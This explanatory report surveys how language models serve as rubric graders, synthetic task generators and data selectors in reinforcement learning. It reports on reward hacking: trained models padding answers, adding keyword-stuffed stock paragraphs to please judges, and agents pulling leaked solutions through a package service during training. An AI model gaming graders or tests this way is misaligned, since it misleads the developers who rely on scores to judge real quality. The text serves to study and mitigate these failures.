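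*How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) reports that DeepSeek cited reward hacking as its reason for not using language models as graders for R1. Moonshot took that risk with K2 in July 2025. Kimi's release page explains that K2 acts as its own critic on open-ended tasks, scoring answers against rubrics. Moonshot keeps updating the critic with attempts at tasks that a program can check, which exposes wrong judgements. It hopes that better judgement on mathematics and code will carry over to essays.

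With K2.5, Moonshot extended model grading from conversation to many kinds of agent work. It uses several alternative rubrics, suited to different kinds of task, to limit reward hacking, but its description of the reward models gives no accuracy figure. DeepSeek has since moved in the same direction. According to the technical notes *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), V4 serves as its own generative reward model on tasks that are hard to verify and is trained jointly to answer and evaluate.

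### What rubric training achieved

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics give a better training signal than a single mark. They collected about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science and had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o write 7 to 20 criteria for every question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, which made 16 attempts at each question. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, judged the attempts.

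In a separate comparison they trained on 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and tested the results on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Single mark from the judge | 23.9% |
| Single mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
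| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The last two rows suggest that models can take over the writing of rubrics, at least in this setting. But the score dropped by almost four points when the model didn't have a good answer to work from. So the expert who used to write the rubric may still have to write that answer.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, which makes some of these gains suspect. A model could have scored well by learning what this particular judge rates highly. The results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, are more trustworthy because the judge's preferences hardly affect them. In the main experiments, rubric training beat training on a single mark by a relative margin of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond and up to 31% on HealthBench. Some of the improvement is therefore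 probably real, but the HealthBench figure could exaggerate it.

Developers can also train the model that writes the rubric. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), this model writes a rubric from the instruction alone. A fixed judge then uses the rubric to score two answers, one of which people preferred. The rubric writer earns a reward of 1 if the preferred answer scores higher, and 0 otherwise. Because the reward depends only on the scores, a rubric could earn it by separating the answers on a feature that has little to do with the task. For example, if the preferred answer happened to be shorter, a rubric that favoured brevity would earn a reward of 1.

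### How often judges are right

Open-ended work usually has no answer key, so researchers compare judges with human experts or stronger models. Mahmoud and colleagues did both. They assembled a panel of three leading models of early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and compared the models' verdicts with those of human graders in medicine and science. The panel members reached a macro-F1 of 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100. This measure gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts and falls when a judge accepts too much or misses too much. Human graders score in the same range when compared with one another on similar material, so part of the disagreement may come from questions on which experts differ.

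They then measured cheaper judges against the panel's majority vote. The columns for wrong acceptance give the share of all verdicts in which the judge credited a criterion that the panel had rejected:

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly accepted, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly accepted, science |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
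| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The weak judges are mostly too lenient. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly marked a criterion as unmet in only 1.0% of its medical verdicts, but wrongly marked one as met in more than a third of them.

Tuning can also make a judge look better than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its instructions on 15 software directories until it exactly matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full suite of 54 code repositories, agreement was 51.9%.

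Even 90% accuracy can be too little for training. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time, on correct and wrong answers alike, and the target model succeeds in 10% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are correct and 900 are wrong. The judge accepts 90 of the correct ones, but it also accepts 90 of the wrong ones, so half of what it accepts is wrong. In general, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

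p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the model's true success rate, a is the share of correct answers the judge accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. With the same judge and a success rate of 50%, 90% of the accepted answers would be correct. At 2%, it would be about 16%.

The judge's errors also distort task selection. If the model's true success rate on a task is 2%, the judge would accept 18 correct and 98 wrong answers out of 1,000, and the task would appear to have an 11.6% pass rate. A task that the model never solves would appear to have a 10% pass rate and could fall within the difficulty band, even though the model can't learn to solve it from the accepted answers.

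How much harm this does depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on the accepted answers in the 10% example would train the model on data that is half wrong. Reinforcement learning is less affected if the errors are random. A correct answer then gets an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favours correct answers, though the signal is about a fifth weaker than with a perfect judge. The harm is greater if the judge makes the same mistake whenever an answer has a particular feature, because answers with that feature then reliably get high rewards and training makes them more common. If the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts rises from 10% to 30%, only a quarter of the accepted answers are correct.

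A second judge helps if its errors are independent of the first's. In the 10% example, accepting only answers that both judges approve would leave 81 correct and 9 wrong answers, or 90% correct. It would also reject 19 correct answers and require up to twice as much grading. The gain is smaller if the judges make the same errors, as two language models may well do.

Something like the 10% example happens in real training. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria for which GPT-4o-mini had just begun to give the target model credit. In the first period they measured, all three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits in medicine and 63% in science, by rubric weight. This would probably surprise someone who knew only that GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical verdicts.

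### Biases that training can exploit

Researchers test for position bias by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders and checking whether its choice changes. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that handle both images and text, found that some models resist position bias much better than others. The same judges were even more vulnerable to length bias, and some strongly favoured wordy responses. Developers can reduce position bias by asking the judge twice, once in each order, but this doubles the number of judgements and does not reduce length bias.

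*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compares four judges and finds that all but one, Skywork, prefer longer responses. It warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences. For example, two judges could each match human choices 80% of the time, while one makes scattered mistakes and the other always errs in favour of the longer answer. The second judge would be worse for training, because a model can easily learn to write more.

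Human judges have some of the same weaknesses as model judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that fake references and rich formatting sway people as well as language models. A model judge that agrees closely with people may have inherited some of their biases.

A judge's preference for its own outputs is harder to measure. As *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes, a model may rank its own text first simply because that text is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this in medical evaluation by comparing how a model ranks its own answer with how other judges rank the same answer, after removing the effect of position. A model therefore shows self-preference only if it ranks its own answers higher than the other judges do, whether those answers are excellent or poor.

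*MM-JudgeBias* finds that its judges tend to give their own responses higher marks. Using a different model as the judge may not solve the problem, since *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave similarly. Self-preference matters for K2 and V4, where the judge and the target model are the same. If every answer in a comparison comes from one model, a general preference for its own work cancels out, but a preference for particular habits in that work would remain, and training could strengthen those habits.

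### Why hard training against a fixed judge lowers quality

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Training against a judge rewards any change that raises the judge's score. Early on, many of these changes also improve true quality, because the answers still leave out important facts or ignore part of the question. As these improvements become harder to find, the model can still raise its score by exploiting the judge's bias. Some of those changes, such as padding, make the answers worse. The judge's score then keeps rising while quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

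Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human preferences, trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised against the smaller ones. As *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises the result, optimisation beyond a certain point lowers the gold score. For the simple method of generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

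gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. (This β is different from the penalty weight in Lambert's objective.) The gold score rises until d = α / 2β and falls afterwards. At d = α / β, the whole gain has disappeared.

Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Under GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. By the end, the panel unanimously rejected 65% of the newly credited criteria in medicine and 75% in science. On HealthBench, the medical model peaked at 0.293 after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the HealthBench score was still rising at the final check, at 0.316. The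 share of rejected credits showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

Model judges wrongly credited answers with meeting a criterion in 53,447 cases. In 36% of these, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In nearly 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

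The target model can also learn to use words that the judge scores highly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system in which a program repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise the agent's score. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the program arrived at instructions that made the agent open every explanation with a stock paragraph full of them. The score went up although the paragraph added nothing to the explanations.

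Training against a rubric can make a model worse in some respects even when the judge applies the rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge to the model it started from. A panel of judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

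The likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to checking for errors or unwanted content. Longer answers earned more credit but also contained more false claims. The judges preferred the original even though language models often favour long answers. That preference is still a judgement by models. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once in each configuration, so the exact numbers could change in a repeat.

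### Remedies and what they cost

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy, and it removed most of the false credit in these experiments. GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which helps explain why weak judges remain common. Averaging several judges' scores reduces the effect of any one judge's exploitable bias, but three judges of the same size cost three times as much as one. Developers can also raise the KL penalty on drift from the starting model, which requires no extra judging but may limit real improvement as well as reward hacking.

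*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can't keep optimising the same set of criteria. Leaving out 30 to 50% worked best. For target models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the score from a stronger judge by up to 3% on a hard version of HealthBench and up to 7% on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The training reward stayed close to its usual level. The gains are modest, but the method adds almost no computation.

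Another option is to stop training before quality falls. The training reward can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising under a weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues instead have the target model write answers while it can see the rubric, then compare how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. If the two probabilities are close, the model has learned to answer as though it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. It needs no outside judge, but each check on 300 prompts takes 3,000 new answers. It also probably wouldn't reveal a bad rubric, because it closely tracks the panel's score, which depends on the same criteria.

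*RubricArmor* repairs bad rubrics before reinforcement learning starts. Adding criteria for false claims, padding and irrelevant material is an obvious improvement, but listing all the ways an answer might mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should contain. Some faults appear only after the model has begun to exploit the rubric. Developers then have to read new answers and revise the criteria during training, which brings back some of the expert work the judge was supposed to save.

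## Models as data generators

The simplest way to generate tasks automatically is to show a language model some examples, ask it for more and throw out the bad ones. This works reasonably well for questions and answers, but tasks for agents are harder to generate because each one needs working software and a reliable way to grade the result.

### Prompt, generate, filter

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started with 175 tasks written by the researchers and their labmates, each an instruction with one worked example. For every new batch, their program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and prompted the base GPT-3 model to write more. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction. For classification tasks, the program had it pick the answer first, because otherwise it tended to write inputs that all had the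 same answer. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote grammatical sentences.

The filter relied mostly on wording. A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction was below 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures shared word sequences. Simple rules removed unusually long or short instructions, requests involving images, and answers that merely repeated the input. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples.

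One of the researchers then checked a random sample of 200 items. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but only 58% of the answers were correct, and 54% of the items had no errors in any part. No step in the filter checked whether the answers were correct, so the errors stayed in the training data.

Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained with human annotations. But the original GPT-3 had usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point, so much of the gain probably came from learning what an answer looks like. Data that is half wrong can teach that, but it is much less suitable for teaching a model to solve hard problems correctly.

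### What an agent task needs

An agent task has four parts (instruction, environment, verifier and reference solution), and each can look fine alone but not fit the others. In the date-parsing task, the instruction could ask for day-first dates while the tests expect month-first ones. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, counts a task as correct only if there is no critical flaw in the instruction, environment or verifier. If each part had an independent 90% chance of being right, only about 66% of the finished tasks would work.

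The verifier usually causes the most trouble. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), which generates tasks such as managing email, calls verification the bottleneck in building environments by hand. Each environment needs its own code to check that the agent took the right actions and produced the right output. A wrong verifier can also do more damage than a wrong answer in Self-Instruct, because it can spoil hundreds of attempts at the same task instead of one training example.

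Generators get around part of the difficulty by posing problems that are easier to make than to solve. Breaking a working function takes one edit, but the solver has to find that edit somewhere in a large project. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) chains together simple computer tasks, each of them easy when it is generated. The generator doesn't need to be able to solve the finished task in one go, so a model can write tasks that are hard even for itself. Leading agents succeeded on 18% of tasks at the lowest difficulty level and 4% at the sixth, and the pipeline cost an average of $0.60 per transcript.

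### From a software project to a finished task

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) generated 50,137 bug-fixing tasks from 128 Python projects. They chose projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars from the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages. They left out the 12 projects in SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software bugs they planned to test their model on.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026) starts from interfaces to online services, sample workspace files and public "skills" (written instructions for agents). In *ClawGym* (2026), a model expands an invented user, a type of situation and a set of basic operations into a task. Invented users make it easy to get variety, but a real software project has a big practical advantage because its developers have already written tests.

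To build the environment, Yang and colleagues gave a coding agent up to 100 steps to install each project and run its tests. A person then spent about seven minutes extracting the correct installation steps from the agent's transcript and about one minute writing code to read the test results. They also checked that more than 80% of the existing tests passed. At eight minutes per project, this comes to about 17 of the roughly 20 hours of human labour they report. All bugs in a project share one container, so the whole collection takes up 295 gigabytes. They estimate that a separate container for every task would have required 50 to 150 terabytes.

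The pipeline then creates bugs, applies each one and runs the tests. It keeps a bug only if at least one test that used to pass now fails. The last column below shows how a small Qwen model scored on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked, after training on 507 solved tasks of each kind:

| How the pipeline makes the bug | Share of candidates that break a test | Cost per candidate | Score after training |
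|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A model inserts a bug on request | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 8.8% |
| A program changes the code by a fixed rule | 40.2% | none | 8.6% |
| A model undoes a past improvement | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 9.2% |
| A program combines earlier bugs | 96.9% | none | not compared |

Yang and colleagues found that the cheapest way to use a model, asking it outright for a bug, produced the worst training data. More of the candidates broke a test than when a model tried to write the function properly and introduced bugs by accident, but training on the requested bugs produced a weaker model. The other three methods' scores are too close to rank, given margins of error of nearly two points.

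The tests also limit which bugs the pipeline can use. If the date-parsing library had no test with a day of 12 or lower, its bug would cause no test to fail, and the pipeline would discard it even though it is realistic.

Each task also needs an instruction, so a model is given the code change, one failing test and the output of the test run, and writes a GitHub-style bug report. In a comparison on 600 tasks, training with these reports gave a score of 7.7%, and training with the original human-written reports gave 7.8%. The code from before the bug serves as the reference solution, so nobody has to write one.

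For tasks built from scratch, developers have to test the verifier more deliberately. FACET, described earlier, runs the verifier once with no solution and once with the reference solution. *PhoneWorld* (2026), which imitates phone apps, writes the task and verifier together. Some of its verifiers check the agent's final answer, and others check whether the app's database contains the right records, so an agent that claims to have booked a table fails if the database has no booking.

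*Veritas* (2026) writes a verifier from the task statement and starting files alone, for tasks that have no known solution. The verifier can return pass, fail or "no verdict". This could extend automatic grading to problems that nobody has solved yet, but it removes the easiest way to find out whether the verifier rejects correct work, which is to run it on a known solution.

Generating the 50,000 tasks cost Yang and colleagues $1,360, or less than three cents per task. That total includes bug reports for only about 10,000 tasks, and reports for the rest would have added about $1,000. Solving the tasks was probably much more expensive. The researchers used stronger models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to make 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, with a spending limit of $2 per attempt. These attempts could have cost up to about $35,800, about 26 times as much as generating the full set.

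Claude's attempts succeeded 36% of the time. Yang and colleagues kept at most three solutions per task, because repeated solutions to easy tasks made the trained model worse. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the remaining 5,016 solutions, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%. Part of this gain is due to Claude's ability, since the model learned from Claude's solutions.

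### Starting from the answer

Research questions don't come with a test suite for checking answers. *TaskCraft* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by choosing the answer before writing the question. In one example, a tool opens Apple's annual report, and a model picks out a number and identifies it as total revenue. The model then writes a question that names the report and asks for its total revenue. An agent has to open the report to answer, and its answer can be checked against the number the model picked.

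The generator makes a question harder by replacing a name in it with a description that requires another search. For example, "Who directed Interstellar?" becomes "Who directed the science-fiction film released on 7 November 2014?" The generator can also join two questions into one.

The pipeline gives each one-step question to an agent with tools and to a model without them, and keeps the question only if the agent finds the answer and the model doesn't. The pass rate was 54.9% at first and 68.1% after Shi and colleagues added successful examples to the prompts. For longer questions, language models check that each new link makes sense and reject any question whose answer is easy to infer. No agent attempts these questions during generation. Skipping that step saves computing and allows questions that are too hard for the agent, but it leaves no proof that any agent can follow the whole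 chain.

People checked 60 one-step questions and found that 95.0% had accurate answers, but only 83.3% had a single possible answer, and 11.7% leaked information. In a separate sample of longer questions, 82.3% of the extensions were valid. If errors are independent, a question extended three times would have three valid extensions only about 56% of the time. An extension can fail by allowing more than one answer, as the Interstellar question would if another science-fiction film had come out on the same day.

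TaskCraft's questions were still useful for training. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 questions and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of practical research tasks. The model scored 42.7% after training on existing multi-step questions and 60.2% after training on TaskCraft questions. They included the existing questions partly to rule out that the model was only learning the output format. In a run on a mixture of the two kinds, reinforcement learning on 8,000 further tasks raised the score only from 60.2% to 60.8%.

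### Reusing environments that already exist

Few of the thousands of agent environments now available online are much use for training a strong model. In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, a study from Tencent, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 47,678 environments and kept 127. Each one they kept had a working reference solution, passed a quality review, and was hard enough that Claude Opus 5 failed at least half of its eight attempts and needed at least 30 turns on average. Many of the rejected environments may therefore have been sound but too easy.

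Fan and colleagues added newly generated environments to reach 500, then had a group of agents make each one gradually harder. They describe the expected solution as a series of situations, each of which calls for a skill, and define difficulty as

difficulty = sum over all steps of [−log p(situation) − log p(skill | situation)]

Here p measures how common a situation is in the world, or how commonly a skill is needed in that situation. An agent makes a task harder by adding steps, replacing a situation with a less common one, or replacing a skill with one less commonly needed in that situation. For the date-parsing task, an added step might be to correct the records that the faulty parser had already misread. After a single round, Claude Opus 5's pass rate had fallen by 7.1 percentage points when steps were added, 4.7 when a situation was replaced and 4.0 when a skill was replaced.

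A reviewing agent must approve the plan before another agent edits the environment. The new version must accept the reference solution, reject an empty one and pass a further review by a model. If the agents can't repair a version that fails, they try a different kind of change. During development, people also inspected the accepted environments and added a criterion to catch each fault the reviewing agents had missed, until they found no more such faults.

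Fan and colleagues then trained two Qwen models, with about 27 and 35 billion parameters, on these environments for 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The models' best scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were 71.5% and 64.9%, gains of 14.4 and 18.0 points. With the same number of environments built around the models' own failures, the best scores were 62.9% and 55.1%. Because these scores are peaks from repeated tests, they are probably a little too high for both methods. Claude Opus 5 wrote the environments. Fan and colleagues have promised results for a model that learns from environments it has built itself, but have not yet reported them.

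Developers can also change a task without editing its software. *EnvHarness* (2026) wraps an environment in a layer that changes the information passing between the environment and the agent. Developers can use this layer to isolate one skill, lengthen a task or adjust its difficulty. IQuest-Q1's developers also reuse verified environments, for example by writing new tasks for them or introducing faults.

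### What developers disclose about their own models

DeepSeek reports more about its generated environments than about its total use of synthetic data. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), one agent generated 1,827 environments for general tasks, and another used millions of GitHub issues and their proposed fixes to build tens of thousands of environments for fixing software. The later report on V4.1-Flash describes its pipeline in detail but doesn't give the number of tasks.

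For each coding task in that pipeline, one agent checks whether a project can run in a container and plans the task. A second agent sets up the container and the tests, and removes anything that would reveal the solution. Several other agents attempt the task. An inspecting agent then reads their transcripts and looks for faults, including loopholes in the grading, and a repair agent fixes them. When DeepSeek reuses a task in a later training run, it checks the task again with the new transcripts.

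DeepSeek also trains the model to write better tasks, rewarding it for tasks that are difficult and correct, though *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls this ability "far from perfect". The paper attributes essentially all of the gains from post-training to increases in the quantity, quality and variety of synthetic data and environments, because the training method was standard. The score on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, rose from 54.4% for V4-Flash to 74.2% for V4.1-Flash. But DeepSeek had also built a new base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

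For pretraining, by contrast, DeepSeek filters out model-written text that adds little information, because it regards such text as a hidden form of duplication that may do harm in long training runs.

NVIDIA gives more exact volumes. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists these sets of examples, among others, for supervised fine-tuning:

| Domain | Examples | Models that generated material |
|---|---:|---|
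| Mathematics, excluding proofs | 3.7 million | DeepSeek-V3.2 and a variant |
| Competitive programming | 3.5 million | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Chip design | about 1.2 million | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B |
| Command-line work | about 370,000 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Code for graphics processors | about 100,000 | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B |

These five sets contain about 8.9 million examples, and some of them are only partly synthetic. The programming problems come from competition websites and much of the chip code comes from public projects, while models wrote the solutions to the problems and the specifications for the code. These models all came from other developers, so models from DeepSeek and OpenAI helped prepare the training data for NVIDIA's models.

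In one experiment on pretraining data, NVIDIA continued training a smaller Nemotron model with added legal datasets. A model had written much of the added data from sources such as court decisions, contracts and regulations. Average accuracy on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, rose from 64.6% to 74.7%.

People helped produce Nemotron's data in several ways. NVIDIA worked with data vendors on hard research questions that take 50 to 100 searches to answer. Its staff wrote strategies for simulated users, such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification. For the safety data, a program translated each example into another language and back, and discarded the 10 to 15% that had changed too much. Staff then read the highest- and lowest-scoring translations to check that the filter was working.

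Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes the data pipeline behind its research agent as fully automatic, without costly human annotation. But such claims usually cover only the steps that turn source material into finished tasks. DeepSeek's pipeline can run in batches without an engineer writing each task, yet it relies on work sessions and failure reports from employees and outside partners. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) generates tasks from skills shared by volunteers. *Micius-Flash* (2026) starts from real work scenarios in semiconductor engineering that experts have reviewed. In all these cases, people still supply much of the evidence about which tasks are worth learning.

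NVIDIA's *Data for Agents* (2026) accepts that synthetic data still needs curation and human judgement, and calls the field "still more craft than formula". It acknowledges these limits even though NVIDIA has a commercial reason to promote synthetic data, since it sells the hardware and develops software for generating it.

### Faults that get past the filters

A reference solution that passes the tests proves that someone with its writer's knowledge can do the task, but not that the instruction contains enough information to do it. Suppose the date-parsing tests require dates in the form 2026-04-03, but the instruction doesn't specify a format. The reference solution passes because the same agent wrote it and the tests. A solver working only from the instruction could write a good repair and still fail. DeepSeek's inspecting agent looks for such mismatches in the transcripts of several solvers.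 If all the solvers fail, though, it may be hard to tell whether the task is impossible or just difficult.

Leaked answers are harder to detect by running solutions, because the reference solution still passes and an empty attempt still fails. The correct code may remain in the project's version history or in an installation cache. When DeepSeek tests its models on coding tasks, it deletes the version history, clears several kinds of cache and restricts internet access. During training, some of its agents still obtained answers through a service that supplies software packages. NVIDIA discards transcripts in which an agent fetches other versions of the code or looks through certain records of past changes. This keeps some suspicious solutions out of the training data but doesn't fix the environment that allowed them.

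TaskCraft uses a model without tools to catch research questions whose answers a model already knows or can guess. But the human reviewers found leaked information in 11.7% of the one-step questions they checked, so this filter misses some cases too.

A verifier may also check the form of the work and ignore its content. Suppose a task asks for a report on misread invoices, and the verifier checks only that a file exists with three headings. It correctly fails an empty attempt and passes the reference report, but it also passes a file with three headings and invented numbers. Developers can catch this by testing the verifier on plausible but wrong solutions, though they have to anticipate the mistakes that would expose the flaw or collect them from agents that have tried the task.

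*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) measures how often generated verifiers agree with people. Its verifiers check several points in each task and cover 92.5% of the stated requirements across 962 tasks. They gave the same verdict as human judges on 84% of 400 attempts. Agreement rose from 81% to 89% over four rounds of improvement. Most of the remaining disagreements arose because the verifier had incomplete information about the app, didn't check everything, or looked for a value in the wrong field.

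Low variety shows only when tasks are compared with each other. Self-Instruct's overlap filter removes instructions with similar wording, but two differently worded tasks can still require the same solution. Luo and colleagues therefore reject a task if it is an old problem with new names and values. Their software compares the two instructions word by word and rejects the new one if only names have changed. In less obvious cases, a judge decides whether someone who had solved the original would have anything new to work out. SWE-smith's 50,000 tasks come from only 128 projects, and one project accounts for 2,277 of them. Tests confirm that each task's bug breaks something, but they don't measure how much a model would still learn from a bug after training on two thousand others from the same project.

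### Why running the task helps so much

About half of SWE-smith's candidate bugs broke no test, and 46% of the sampled Self-Instruct items had some fault. SWE-smith's pipeline ran the tests and removed the bugs that broke none, but most of the Self-Instruct errors went into the training data.

A generator doesn't need to be reliable if a program can reliably identify its good candidates. If each candidate costs *c* and a share *y* of them is usable, a usable one costs *c* / *y*. For the bugs that arose when a model rewrote a function, that is 3.93¢ / 0.35, or about 11¢. Even if only one candidate in a hundred were usable, a usable one would cost less than $4. But at that rate, a judge that is right 90% of the time would accept about 11 bad candidates for every good one.

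When NVIDIA generates code for graphics processors, a program compiles each candidate, compares its numerical results with the correct ones and measures its speed. The pipeline rejects anything that doesn't work and keeps the fastest of the rest. For scientific reasoning, NVIDIA instead uses a judge to assess the format and the quality of the reasoning, so the judge's mistakes can affect that data.

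Running the code can't show that a task resembles real work, however. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that a model trained on SWE-smith did slightly worse than one trained on SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of real software issues. The paper concludes that realistic data is inherently more effective than large amounts of synthetic data. That conclusion is too broad for one comparison, since the two sets also draw on different projects. In SWE-smith's own experiments, training on two of the three artificial kinds of bug worked about as well as training on reversed human changes. But SWE-smith's tests show only that a bug breaks something, so a pipeline could fill a training set with faults that no programmer would make.

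## Models as adversarial data selectors

Running the code can confirm that a task works, but a working task may teach the target model nothing because it is too easy or too hard. An adversarial data selector therefore has to find tasks that expose a weakness the model could plausibly overcome. Without that last condition, the method would not work, because the easiest way to make a model fail is to give it an impossible task.

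### Why attempts have to disagree

Under GRPO, a group of attempts that all get the same reward doesn't change the model. The chance of this is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and assume that the *n* attempts in a group are independent. They all succeed with probability p^n and all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the group contains at least one success and one failure is therefore

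1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate *p* | Mixed group, 8 attempts | Mixed group, 64 attempts | Variance p(1 − p) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47.4% | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 96.2% | 0.048 |
| 0.10 | 57.0% | 99.9% | 0.090 |
| 0.375 | 97.6% | nearly 100% | 0.234 |
| 0.50 | 99.2% | nearly 100% | 0.250 |
| 0.90 | 57.0% | 99.9% | 0.090 |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 47.4% | 0.010 |

With groups of eight, a task that the model solves 1% of the time is useless in about 12 groups out of 13. Raising the group to 64 attempts makes it useful nearly half the time, but takes eight times as much computing. The exact success rate hardly matters in the middle of the range. If the date-parsing task's true rate is the 37.5% that the eight rollouts suggested, it gives a mixed group almost as often as a task at 50%.

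The last column is the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1. For groups of two, the formula above reduces to 2p(1 − p), twice the variance. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) uses the variance to measure how much a question can teach and calls it learnability. *LearnAlign* (2025) gives an intuitive reason for multiplying *p* by 1 − *p*. The first measures how often the model produces a correct answer to learn from, and the second measures how much room it has to improve.

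Foster and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. A small training step raises the expected reward by roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, which is the list of changes to the weights that would raise the reward fastest. Under some assumptions about which quantities are uncorrelated, they show that

squared gradient length ≤ sensitivity × p(1 − p)

where sensitivity measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's answers respond to changes in its weights. This is only an upper limit. A question with low learnability can't help much, but a question with high learnability might not help either. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to standard GRPO, which divides by the spread of the scores and so cancels the factor p(1 − p). With that division, a rare success gets a large weight, though a group without any disagreement still contributes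 nothing. Foster and colleagues note that several attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's early reasoning model worked much better without the division.

### Selecting questions during training

Foster and colleagues turned this into a simple procedure called LILO. At each training step, they draw four times as many questions as they need, have the model attempt each one eight times, and train on those with the highest estimated learnability. They tested it on mathematics with two small models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. PPO and VinePPO in the table are alternatives to GRPO, and the speed-up compares how many steps each version needed to reach the ordinary version's best score:

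| Training method and questions | Ordinary training | With selection | Speed-up in steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO, competition mathematics | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5× |
| PPO, school mathematics | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9× |
| VinePPO, competition mathematics | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2× |
| VinePPO, school mathematics | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3× |
| GRPO, mixed mathematics | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5× |

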